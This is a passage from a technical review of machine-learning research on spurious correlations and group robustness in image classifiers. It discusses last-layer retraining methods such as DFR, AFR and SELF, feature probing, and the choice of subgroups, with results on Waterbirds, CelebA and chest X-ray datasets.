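With m₁ = m₂ = 2, equal groups give τ = 0 and b = 0, and accuracy is 92.1% in every group. Pan and colleagues then calculated the average accuracy over the four groups for 117,649 other mixtures. None can beat the balanced mixture, because the theory assumes unlimited data and tests on equal groups, but a tenth of them scored at least 91.8%.

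Average accuracy over groups can stay nearly the same while worst-group accuracy falls. Raising τ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the average by only 0.3 points, to 91.8%, but lowers accuracy in the two groups with a misleading attribute from 92.1% to 89.7%. Pan and colleagues chose the average because it changes smoothly with the group sizes. They acknowledge that its general relationship to worst-group accuracy is an open question, so their experiments matter more here than the theory.

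They use the theory to decide which examples to add. After training one ERM network, they estimate m₁ and m₂ from its accuracy on each group. They calculate which small change in the group proportions would raise the average fastest, and repeat the calculation as the proportions change. The proportions often don't move straight towards equal groups, especially when nearly all the data have the same label.

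To test the method on last-layer retraining, Pan and colleagues replaced the balanced held-out set with one of the same size in the calculated, unequal proportions, and kept everything else the same. DFR maintained its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Three related methods that need fewer group labels, or none, did as well as before or better. A developer who is short of minority examples may be able to fill part of the retraining set with examples that are easier to collect.

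The method appeared to help more when Pan and colleagues trained whole networks on a growing dataset. They started from three unbalanced mixtures on each of four datasets and added examples in 15 steps. The calculated path gave higher worst-group accuracy than the direct path to balance in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. Pan and colleagues chose starting mixtures for which the theory predicted a large difference, so a typical dataset would probably benefit less.

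Relaxing the balance also means that subsampling discards less data. In a synthetic version of Waterbirds whose smallest group had 28 images, exact balance left 112 images. The calculated mixture kept 454, in groups of 190, 28, 209 and 27, and worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 83.7% to 84.8%. The baseline needs checking, though, because Pan and colleagues report an average accuracy over groups of 77.7% for the balanced version, and an average cannot be lower than the worst group's 83.7%.

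## When the hidden features are good enough, and when they are not

A new last layer can only reweight the features the network already has, so its success depends on what they contain. Researchers test this with a probe, a linear classifier fitted on the frozen features, here using group-balanced held-out data as in DFR. The probe's worst-group accuracy shows how well a linear layer can recover the core feature.

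A high score on new images shows that the features hold the information in a form that a linear layer can use, though the network may have learned the core feature in pretraining rather than from its training data. A low score is harder to interpret. The information may be missing, the features may hold it in a form that a linear layer cannot use, or there may be too few balanced examples to fit 2,048 weights.

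### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues first tested networks without a probe. They trained ResNet-50 networks, starting from ImageNet weights, on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
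|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It got only 38.4% of its worst group right on the usual images, but 94% when the birds were shown against a grey background, close to the score of the network trained on birds alone. So it could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds overrode that evidence in the usual images. In the reverse task, a network trained to name the background, with birds that always matched it, similarly scored 36.1% on the usual images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

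The network in the last row was trained without misleading backgrounds, yet it lost 20 points when backgrounds appeared. A low score on the usual images can therefore come from unfamiliar clutter as well as from a learned correlation.

All these networks started from ImageNet weights, though, and ImageNet contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also probed features from networks trained with and without ImageNet pretraining.

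| Source of the features | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset itself, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Without ImageNet pretraining, the Waterbirds probe did little better than guessing. The 4,795 training images are apparently too few for a network to learn what waterbirds look like. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, ERM produced good features without pretraining. The claim that ERM learns the core feature is therefore well supported on CelebA, but on Waterbirds the network gets that feature mostly from pretraining.

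### A simple cue on top of a harder one

Dominoes images avoid the problem of pretraining, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on them from random weights. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determines the label and is harder. It shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The two halves agree in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Shah and colleagues had used the version with cars and trucks and 100% agreement.

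Blacking out the digit may not stop the network from using the top half of the image, because an empty top half looks more like a 1 than a 0, which has more white pixels. The probe avoids this problem by learning new weights on complete images.

When the two halves agreed in 95% or 99% of images, the probe did almost as well as a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone. When they always agreed, every network scored 0% on its worst group, and how much the probe could recover depended on how difficult the bottom half was. For comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the digits alone and probed these networks for the bottom half.

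| Bottom half | Probe, network trained on digits alone | Probe, network trained on both halves in perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | about the same |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | about the same |

A network that has only learned to tell 0 from 1 can tell coats from dresses 92% of the time when given a new last layer. The high score for clothes is therefore no evidence that the other network learned anything about clothes. For vehicles, the probe scored only about 11 points above guessing, and a better last layer could not have made that network accurate on vehicles.

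When the digit and vehicle always agree, the digit predicts every label and the network can minimise the loss without learning about vehicles, but a 1% minority was enough to change that. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) theoretically analyses a two-layer convolutional network that quickly learns the spurious feature while its core feature barely changes from initialisation.

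ColorMNIST shows the decline in finer steps. Each of its five classes is a pair of digits with a typical colour, and the classifier is a small convolutional network.

| Correlation between digit class and colour | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the probes as close to that optimum, which is fair for correlations up to 95%. At 99.5% and 100%, the probes fall 14 and 17 points short, respectively, and reweighting the last layer is unlikely to recover much of that gap. Training lasted only five epochs, so at 99.5% it may have ended before the rare exceptions had much effect.

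A similar limit appears in ImageNet networks, which tend to classify by texture. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of the cases where it chose one of the two. Fitting a new last layer on images with their textures removed raised this to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network on those images, which raised it to 81.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend full retraining for the strongest preference for shape.

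### Which training choices improve the features

Methods such as group DRO raise worst-group accuracy, but the gain could come from better features or from better weights on the same features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) separates the two by fitting a new last layer to every trained network on balanced data. On Waterbirds, this step raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no method's features beat ERM's by more than 1 or 2 points.

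Retraining the last layer did not improve the best group DRO networks on most datasets, so their original last layers were already close to optimal for their features. The exception was FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, where the retraining data came from later years than the training data and helped the network adapt to those years.

This comparison between methods would come out the same if all of them had learned poor features. On FMoW, the best features that Izmailov and colleagues found gave a worst-group accuracy of only 50.6%, still above the previous record of 47.6%.

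The choice of network mattered much more than the choice of robustness method. The comparison covered 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of FMoW and CXR-14, a set of chest X-rays. On all but the X-rays, networks with higher average accuracy also had better features. Worst-group accuracy before retraining the last layer was a less reliable guide. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest, at 51%, but ConvNeXt-XLarge had a higher average accuracy and gave better results after retraining. Average accuracy is thus a reasonable way to choose a network if its last layer will be retrained, but a poor one if the network will be used as it is. There was no clear difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

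Pretraining also had a large effect. A ConvNeXt-Large network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which has 22,000 classes, scored 94.0% on Waterbirds with only a new last layer. When all its weights were first trained on Waterbirds, it scored 94.3%. Because ImageNet-22k includes many of the same kinds of bird, Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. Training on the dataset itself helped more on CelebA, where the best features scored 88.3% without it and 92.2% with it.

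Regularisation, by contrast, seems to help mostly by changing the last layer. On CelebA, training without a weight penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was retrained, about 5 points below the best, but the highest afterwards. Early stopping also made little difference to the features. The strong penalties and early stopping that group DRO needed in 2019 may therefore have helped mainly by improving how the network weighted its features.

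Data augmentation can damage the hidden features if it obscures what the classifier needs to learn. Blending pairs of images lowered accuracy after retraining on FMoW from 42% to 30%. Erasing random rectangles also lowered it on Waterbirds, possibly because a rectangle can cover the whole bird but rarely the whole background.

Fitting a new last layer rarely helped on the chest X-rays. This could be because the network already weights its features correctly, as Izmailov and colleagues suggest, or because it lacks the features it needs. Kina and Petersen, working on the same diagnosis with the same architecture, attributed the problem to the classification head. But they compared collapsed lungs without a chest drain against healthy lungs with one, whereas Izmailov and colleagues compared each kind of collapsed lung, with or without a drain, against all the healthy lungs. Relying on drains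 lowers measured performance less in the second comparison.

### Features that mix the two signals

Sometimes the core information is present, but in the same hidden features as the spurious information. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked for this in photographs of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Their training set had 14,445 benign lesions and 1,914 malignant ones. 46% of the benign images showed coloured patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To test the missing combination, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set. They then applied DFR to a pretrained ResNet-50.

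| Group | ERM | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, using "worst group" to mean the group that did worst under ERM. After retraining, benign lesions without a patch became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose to 77.7%.

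The ERM column looks more like the effect of a rare label than of a misleading patch. In training, patches appeared only on benign skin, yet adding one to a malignant image did not lower the network's accuracy. On images without patches, the new last layer did little more than move the threshold. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, the accuracies imply that the two classes' means were 1.95 standard deviations apart before retraining and 1.84 after. The best threshold on the original scores would then have classified about 83% of each class correctly, compared with 77.7% for the new layer.

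After retraining, a patch raised accuracy on both classes, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. If the network simply treated the patch as evidence for "benign", accuracy on malignant lesions should have fallen. Perhaps the network can distinguish pasted patches from real ones, and the new layer uses pasted patches as a sign of cancer. In that case, the data contained a new spurious correlation even though the groups were equal in size.

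Le and colleagues based their own conclusion on activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a score. In some images, the retrained network's maps still highlighted the patch as well as the lesion. Retraining had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those on neurons that responded only to patches. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion only when there was no patch, and otherwise responded to the patch. The paper shows only a few examples, and Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that results on one dataset may not carry over to others.

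*Deep Attention Reweighting* measures the mixing more directly, on Dominoes images with cars and trucks. For each image it replaces the bottom half with another image's and records the total change in the network's output, E_core. It does the same with the top half to get E_spu. The core effect percentage is

100% × average of E_core / (E_core + E_spu).

A network that used only the vehicle would score 100%, and one that used only the digit would score 0%.

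| Network | Core effect percentage |
|---|---|
| ERM, digit unrelated to the label | 95.6% |
| ERM, digit correlated with the label | 69.9% |
| New last layer (DFR) | 81.6% |
| DFR plus an extra layer | 83.0% |
| DFR plus the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New pooling step and last layer | 95.2% |

The paper traces most of the remaining reliance on the digit to average pooling, the step just before the last layer in ResNets and many other image networks. The convolutional layers produce a grid of numbers for each feature, and average pooling replaces each grid with its mean. Suppose one feature responds to straight edges on a grid of four positions. The side of a truck gives 4 at a bottom position, the stroke of a 1 gives 4 at a top position, and each gives 0 elsewhere. Both grids have a mean of 1, so the last layer, which receives only the mean, cannot distinguish an edge in the top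 half of the image from one in the bottom half. In the trained networks, most whole grids responded to both halves, while single positions usually responded to only one.

The proposed remedy replaces the plain mean with a weighted one,

h_j = Σ_p a_j(p) A_j(p),

where A_j(p) is the value of feature j at position p. A small attention module computes the weights a_j(p) from each image. Developers train this module and the last layer on balanced data and leave the rest of the network frozen.

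The next table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18, trained from random weights, on minority-group examples. These figures pool all the minority groups, so they cannot be compared with worst-group accuracies elsewhere. Spawrious and Spuco-Animals are two more datasets of animal pictures with misleading backgrounds.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | New pooling and last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
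| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

The new pooling step beat DFR by 1 to 4 points on every dataset. DFR's gain over ERM was larger each time, so mixing accounts for a real but smaller part of the problem. The new step brought no improvement on coloured digits, as expected, because it separates signals by position and the colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

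### Information that is easier to reach in earlier layers

If pooling can blur the core feature, other late layers might blur it too. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted probes at every stage of frozen networks, including some trained on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several misleading attributes.

With plenty of balanced data, using an earlier layer made almost no difference on Waterbirds (94.0% against 93.9%) but gained 6.3 points on MultiCelebA. Uselis and Oh chose the best layer with hindsight here, which exaggerates small gains. Earlier layers had a much larger advantage when at most 3% of the balanced data was available, leading by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

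They also fitted probes on the original, unbalanced training data and used balanced data only to choose the layer.

| Probe fitted on the training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiCelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 79.4% | 56.0% | 20.8% |
| Best earlier layer | 87.1% | 82.0% | 46.0% |

The final hidden features may fit the training images too closely. For each group, Uselis and Oh compared the average distance between training and test images with the average distance among training images. In the CelebA networks, the minority's test images differed noticeably from its training images in the last hidden layer, but hardly at all in earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues had proposed this shift to explain why reused data works less well.

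Using all the layers at once helps less than one might expect from these figures. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, selected the most useful features from the whole network and fitted a new classifier to them on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with ordinary DFR on CelebA (88.6% against 86.0%) but lower on Waterbirds (90.9% against 92.8%). On HAM10000, a set of skin images, it was 69.7% against 67.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers.

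Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer by layer, module by module* that, in pretrained vision transformers, probes trained on deep layers perform worse than those trained on earlier layers mainly when the new task's images differ from the pretraining images. Checking earlier layers is therefore most worthwhile for unusual data such as medical scans.

### Rare attributes, rare labels and absent groups

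Most of this evidence concerns spurious correlations. Yang and colleagues compared them with three other problems: rare attributes, rare labels, and attributes entirely absent from the training data. They trained the hidden features and the last layer separately on 12 datasets, with or without balancing at each stage. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in points.

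| Main problem in the data | Balancing while training the features | Balancing while training the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare attribute | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rare label | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Absent attribute | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM features are good enough for spurious correlations and rare labels but not for the other two problems. Their evidence on rare attributes is weaker than it looks, because their default setting assumes that nobody knows the attributes, so methods that would balance the groups balance the labels instead. In MultiNLI, which they classify as a rare-attribute case, the labels are already balanced, so there is almost nothing to correct. DFR scored 63.8% there, below ERM's 66.4%. When Kirichenko and colleagues balanced the actual groups, DFR gained 9 points on the same dataset. The features were evidently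 better than the zero in the table implies, and DFR had lacked the group labels it needed to use them.

The same setting explains why rare labels gained most, since balancing the labels is the right remedy for them. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with both rare labels and rare attributes, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. Even then, the features may not be good, as Wei and colleagues found with the rarest classes of CIFAR-100.

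A group absent from the training data may be a new combination of familiar parts, or it may contain kinds of objects that are new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues removed waterbirds on land, but the training data still included waterbirds and land separately, so the network's features were good enough for the missing combination. In Entity-30, a set of ImageNet photographs, the training images for "vegetables" show some vegetables and the test images show others, which may need features that the network never formed.

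Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested which part of a trained network to adjust when a small sample of the new data is available. Adjusting only the last layer worked best for Waterbirds and CelebA, while adjusting a middle block worked best for Entity-30 and Living-17, a similar dataset of animals. On FMoW, using a vision transformer, accuracy on the new data was 35.5% without adjustment, 36.9% after adjusting the last layer and 44.9% after adjusting the last three blocks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the shapes and spacing of buildings differ between regions, so the network needs different features and not just different weights on the existing ones.

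### Telling missing features from bad weighting

A developer with some group-labelled data that the network has not seen can find out which problem they have.

1. Split the data into a part for fitting, a part for choosing settings and a part for testing. Measure the original network's worst-group accuracy on the test part, and call it A.
2. Fit a new last layer on group-balanced examples from the first part, and call its worst-group accuracy on the test part B.
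3. Repeat step 2 with half as many examples. If B is still rising with the amount of data, a low B may only reflect a small sample.
4. Find a realistic target, R. This could be the score of a network trained on data without the correlation, or of a new last layer on a stronger pretrained network.
5. Fit probes on earlier layers, and on the features before average pooling if the network has that step.
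6. Probe the network as it was before training on the task. If that score is close to B, training on the task added little to the core feature.

| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| B well above A and close to R | bad weighting | keep the new last layer, or try group thresholds |
| B well below R, earlier layers better | late layers lose or blur the core feature | a classifier on an earlier layer, or a different pooling step |
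| B well below R, earlier layers no better | missing features | stronger pretraining, more varied minority examples, retraining more of the network |
| A, B and R all close | the task is hard, or R is too low | better inputs or labels, or a stronger reference |

The share of the gap that the last layer can close is roughly

(B − A) / (R − A).

If A is below the accuracy of random guessing, that accuracy should replace A in the formula, because a classifier can reach it without any useful features. For ColorMNIST with a correlation of 95%, A is 40.8%, B is 91.6% and R is 94.5%, so a new last layer closes 95% of the gap. With a perfect correlation, it closes 77% of the gap, measured from the 20% that guessing would give. For the Waterbirds network trained from random weights, a new last layer raised accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%, but this closed only 9% of the gap between the 50% that guessing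 would give and the pretrained network's 92.9%.

Small groups make all of these figures uncertain. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is about 5 points for a test group of 60 examples and about 3 points for a group of 180, like CelebA's blond men. A difference of 2 or 3 points between B and an earlier layer is therefore no reason to rebuild the classifier. The group labels also need to capture the cue that the network uses. In the skin images, balancing the numbers of lesions with and without patches would not reveal that one class had real patches and the other had pasted ones.

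## Correcting the gap when group labels are missing or wrong

Nearly every remedy so far needs group labels at some stage. A classifier's training data already includes class labels, but someone has to record the attributes that define groups separately and know in advance which ones matter. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review of AI-assisted medical devices approved in the US. Fewer than 19% came with results by age group, fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1% with socioeconomic factors. Collecting such data takes time and staff, and privacy rules can prevent it.

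| Remedy | Group labels on training data | Group labels on held-out data | Attribute of each new example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, or balancing the groups | all examples | to choose settings | no |
| Balancing the class labels | no | to choose settings | no |
| One offset for every image | no | to choose the offset | no |
| Group thresholds | no | to choose the thresholds | yes |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | no | to fit the last layer and choose settings | no |

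Group thresholds are the hardest to use in practice because they require group labels at prediction time. A hospital that does not record race cannot apply race-specific thresholds, even if it could choose them using a research dataset that includes race. DFR needs group labels only for a held-out set, and three methods from 2023 try to reduce that requirement further.

### Balancing the held-out set by class

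LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested a version of DFR that needs no group labels because it balances the held-out set by class instead of by group. The table gives their worst-group accuracies in per cent, including those for selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), another method from the paper, which selects a small part of the held-out set.

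| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes, held-out data included | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| New last layer, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| New last layer, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Averaged over the four datasets, class balancing reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without balancing. But two of the datasets are poor tests of class balancing. The Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class (133 of each for waterbirds), so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In MultiNLI the classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing.

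On CelebA, which is more informative, class balancing raises the share of blond men in the held-out data from about 1% to 3%. That was enough to raise worst-group accuracy by 32 points, though it stayed 13 points below DFR. LaBonte and colleagues found similar evidence in a separate experiment, where they started from a group-balanced set and replaced most of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, for instance, the set went from 92 blond men and 92 blond women to 23 men and 161 women. With a quarter of the worst group's examples left, the new layer still achieved 67% of the improvement over ERM, averaged across the datasets.

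### Choosing held-out examples by disagreement

SELF looks for minority examples without group labels. It compares the finished ERM network with a copy saved early in training and selects the held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. Only these examples need class labels. SELF then fine-tunes the last layer on them, starting from the ERM weights. This required fewer than 3% of the held-out class labels, and in some cases only 20 labels.

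The toy network from the first section shows why disagreement identifies the minority. Its last layer computes s + 2t, where s is the bird and t the background. If the early copy relied even more on the background and computed 0.5s + 2.5t, a waterbird on water would score 3 under both networks, but a waterbird on land would score −1 under the original and −2 under the early copy. Shifting weight between the two features changes the score only when they have opposite signs, so the networks would also disagree on the minority if the early copy relied less on the background. LaBonte and colleagues prove this for a linear layer, assuming that both networks have the same hidden features and the same total weight on the core and spurious parts.

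Methods such as Just Train Twice, by contrast, select examples that an early network gets wrong, which works only if that network is more biased than the later one. On CivilComments the early network was less biased, since worst-group accuracy fell as training went on. Selecting its mistakes gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 79.1% for selecting by disagreement. On MultiNLI, selecting mistakes did better, with 73.3% compared with 70.7%.

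One control result casts some doubt on the idea that SELF works by finding minority examples. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen, class-balanced held-out examples scored 80.2% on CelebA and 80.5% on CivilComments. The CelebA average is higher than the 73.7% from ordinary class-balanced retraining, even though random selection includes no more blond men than class balancing does. Selecting by disagreement is at least more reliable on CelebA, where the random-selection runs varied by 6.4 points.

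### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keep all the held-out examples and weight them by how badly the ERM network does on each. Their method, AFR, trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and fits the last layer on the remaining 20%. The second step needs new images because the network makes no errors on those it trained on. Held-out example i gets the weight

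μᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γ pᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γ pⱼ).

Here pᵢ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, β(y) is one divided by the number of held-out examples of class y, and γ controls how much extra weight badly predicted examples get. The new layer minimises the weighted loss plus λ times its squared distance from the old layer. This penalty keeps the new layer from fitting the minority in ways that make predictions worse for other examples.

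Suppose a held-out set contains two waterbirds, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 90% for the one on water and 10% for the one on land. With γ = 0, each gets half the weight. With γ = 4, the exponentials are exp(−3.6) = 0.027 and exp(−0.4) = 0.670, so the bird on water gets 4% of the weight and the bird on land gets 96%, or 24.5 times as much. The Waterbirds training data contain 18.9 waterbirds on water for each one on land. At that ratio, if every waterbird had the same predicted probability as the example from its group, γ = 4 would nearly balance the groups, with 44% of the total weight on the water group and 56% on the land group.

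Weighting examples unequally reduces the effective sample size, which Qiu and colleagues measure as 1/Σμᵢ², where μᵢ is the weight on example i. This is 2 for two equal weights and 1.08 for weights of 4% and 96%.

AFR came fairly close to DFR on most datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds (DFR 92.9%), 73.4% on MultiNLI (74.7%) and 68.7% on CivilComments (70.1%). On a set of chest X-rays from two sources, where the source was a misleading clue to pneumonia, worst-group accuracy was 4.4% for ERM, 56.0% for AFR and 59.8% for DFR.

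CelebA was the exception, at 82.0% against 88.3%. The ERM network also does badly on many blond women, who outnumber blond men by 16 to 1 in the training data, so weights based on errors go mostly to women. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the ERM prediction and the class label, but it could not balance the groups either, so a better formula would not solve this. Retraining on the same data with weights based on the true groups reached 86%, so the missing 4 points come from information that the predictions do not contain.

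### The "free lunch" of 2023

The held-out data in the first table came from the benchmarks' validation sets. LaBonte and colleagues then asked whether a developer with only a training set should hold part of it back. They trained a network on one part, usually 95%, and fitted a new last layer on the rest, balancing the classes in both steps. They compared this with class-balanced ERM on the whole training set.

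| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all the training data | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| New last layer on the same, reused data | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| New last layer on the part held back | 77.4% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% |

Holding back some data for the second stage gained up to 17.7 points without extra data or labels, which the paper called a "free lunch". The paper left the cause of this gain open. It was puzzling because a random split leaves both parts with the same group imbalance, so the minority's share was no larger in the second stage.

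In December 2025 Hill and colleagues, including two of the 2023 paper's three authors, cast doubt on much of their original hypothesis. Neural collapse, the shrinking of each class's training features towards a single point, could not be the cause because it had not occurred in their networks. The hypothesis also held that gradient descent on the held-out features would approach the maximum-margin classifier, which might treat the groups more equally.

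The results did not support the maximum-margin explanation either. The new last layer was still some way from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps, as expected from the slow 1/log t convergence rate. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

A held-out set that was better balanced than the training set predicted successful retraining, as in Hill and colleagues' experiments with controlled group ratios. When they left the benchmarks at their natural proportions and did no balancing in either stage, retraining did no better than ERM on any of the four datasets, and sometimes did worse.

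The ERM networks in the 2023 comparison balanced their classes by sampling the rare class more often, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments when the whole network trains for long. Retraining only the last layer on fixed features avoids this instability. It brought accuracy back to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM network, so much of the apparent gain only made up for a poor baseline. Hill and colleagues attribute the gain on Waterbirds to the better-balanced validation set. That explains the 92.6% in the first table but not the 77.4% in the second, which came from training data alone. That 4.8-point gain may be luck, since the ERM runs varied by 3.2 points and the 77.4% is the best of four splits.

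Group balance probably does not explain everything. Three combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation, and the random version of SELF did better than its group balance would suggest. Retraining and full training at the same group ratio also matched less closely on CelebA, where the correlation fell to 0.35 in one setting, than on CivilComments, where it was always above 0.99. Still, holding back an equally imbalanced fraction of the data is not a remedy in itself, and a developer should first check how the baseline balances its classes.

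The same explanation applies to AFR, whose weights approximately balance the groups. With γ = 0, AFR is class-balanced retraining. If balance is what matters, DFR is probably close to the best that any last-layer retraining can do without group labels.

### Labels for choosing the settings

Methods described as working "without group labels" often avoid them only when fitting the weights. SELF and AFR both choose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set, which can be small. On Waterbirds, AFR came near its best accuracy with five group-labelled examples, whereas DFR, which had to fit its output layer to those five, fell below ERM. Five examples give little information about which setting is best, but they were enough for AFR because the choice hardly mattered. With λ set to zero, every γ from 0 to 30 beat ERM by a wide margin.

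Recent methods still depend on labelled validation data. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train the hidden features without group labels, then use labelled validation data to fit a new last layer for each of several saved networks and to pick the best result. Their average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the previous best method with the same access to labels. Like Izmailov and colleagues, they judge a network's features only after retraining its last layer.

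*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests its method on Waterbirds, using group labels only to measure the final accuracy. The method weights training examples using a reference set, which in this test is the whole validation set. The paper attributes part of the good result to the balanced backgrounds in that set. Testing a label-free method on Waterbirds with the usual validation data therefore supplies some group information indirectly.

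### Groups drawn along the wrong line

A developer may have group labels for the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) begins with a real chest X-ray classifier that did better for one sex. Rebalancing the sexes had not helped. The network was using chest drains and wires as clues to disease, and these appeared at different rates in men's and women's images. Once the test data were balanced for the drains and wires, accuracy was equal for both sexes.

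The experiments recreate this situation in four datasets. In the X-ray version, the label is fluid around the lung, the misleading attribute A is the presence of a pacemaker, and the second attribute S is sex. A matches the label in 95% of the training examples for one sex and 80% for the other. A network that relies on A will therefore show an accuracy gap between the sexes on data like its training data, even though the pacemaker is what misleads it. The test data contain all eight combinations of label, A and S in equal numbers.

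The table shows what happened when group DRO and resampling used different groups. Accuracy and gap are averages over the two methods, measured across the values of S. The distance says how far resampling leaves the training data from the balanced test data. It is Σₖ (1/8) log( (1/8) / pₖ ), where pₖ is the share of combination k after resampling. (Alloula and colleagues write the two distributions in the opposite order, but this version reproduces their numbers.)

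| Groups used for the correction | Distance | Worst accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| S | 0.527 | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| S and label | 0.527 | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Random groups | 0.527 | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| A and label | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| A and label, half the group labels wrong | 0.189 | 74.1% | 5.6 |
| A, S and label | 0 | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Balancing by A and the label halved the gap between the values of S. Balancing by S left the gap as large as before because its two values were already equally common, so resampling them changed nothing. A still matched the label in most examples of each value. Across all groupings and datasets, the distance predicted performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97.

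Alloula and colleagues conclude that correcting on the groups where a gap appears can do more harm than no correction. The table alone shows only that it doesn't help, because the differences from ERM are about one point and the runs varied by more than two. The evidence for harm is that AUROC fell in 10 of 16 experiments when they used S, by as much as 0.14 for a method that tries to remove group information from the hidden features.

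Mislabelling up to 10% of the groups had little effect, and using the right attribute still beat ERM even when half the group labels were wrong. Splitting groups more finely than necessary did no harm either, so a developer who is unsure which attribute matters can include several. However, the study covers only spurious correlations, and the right attribute was known because it had been planted in the data.

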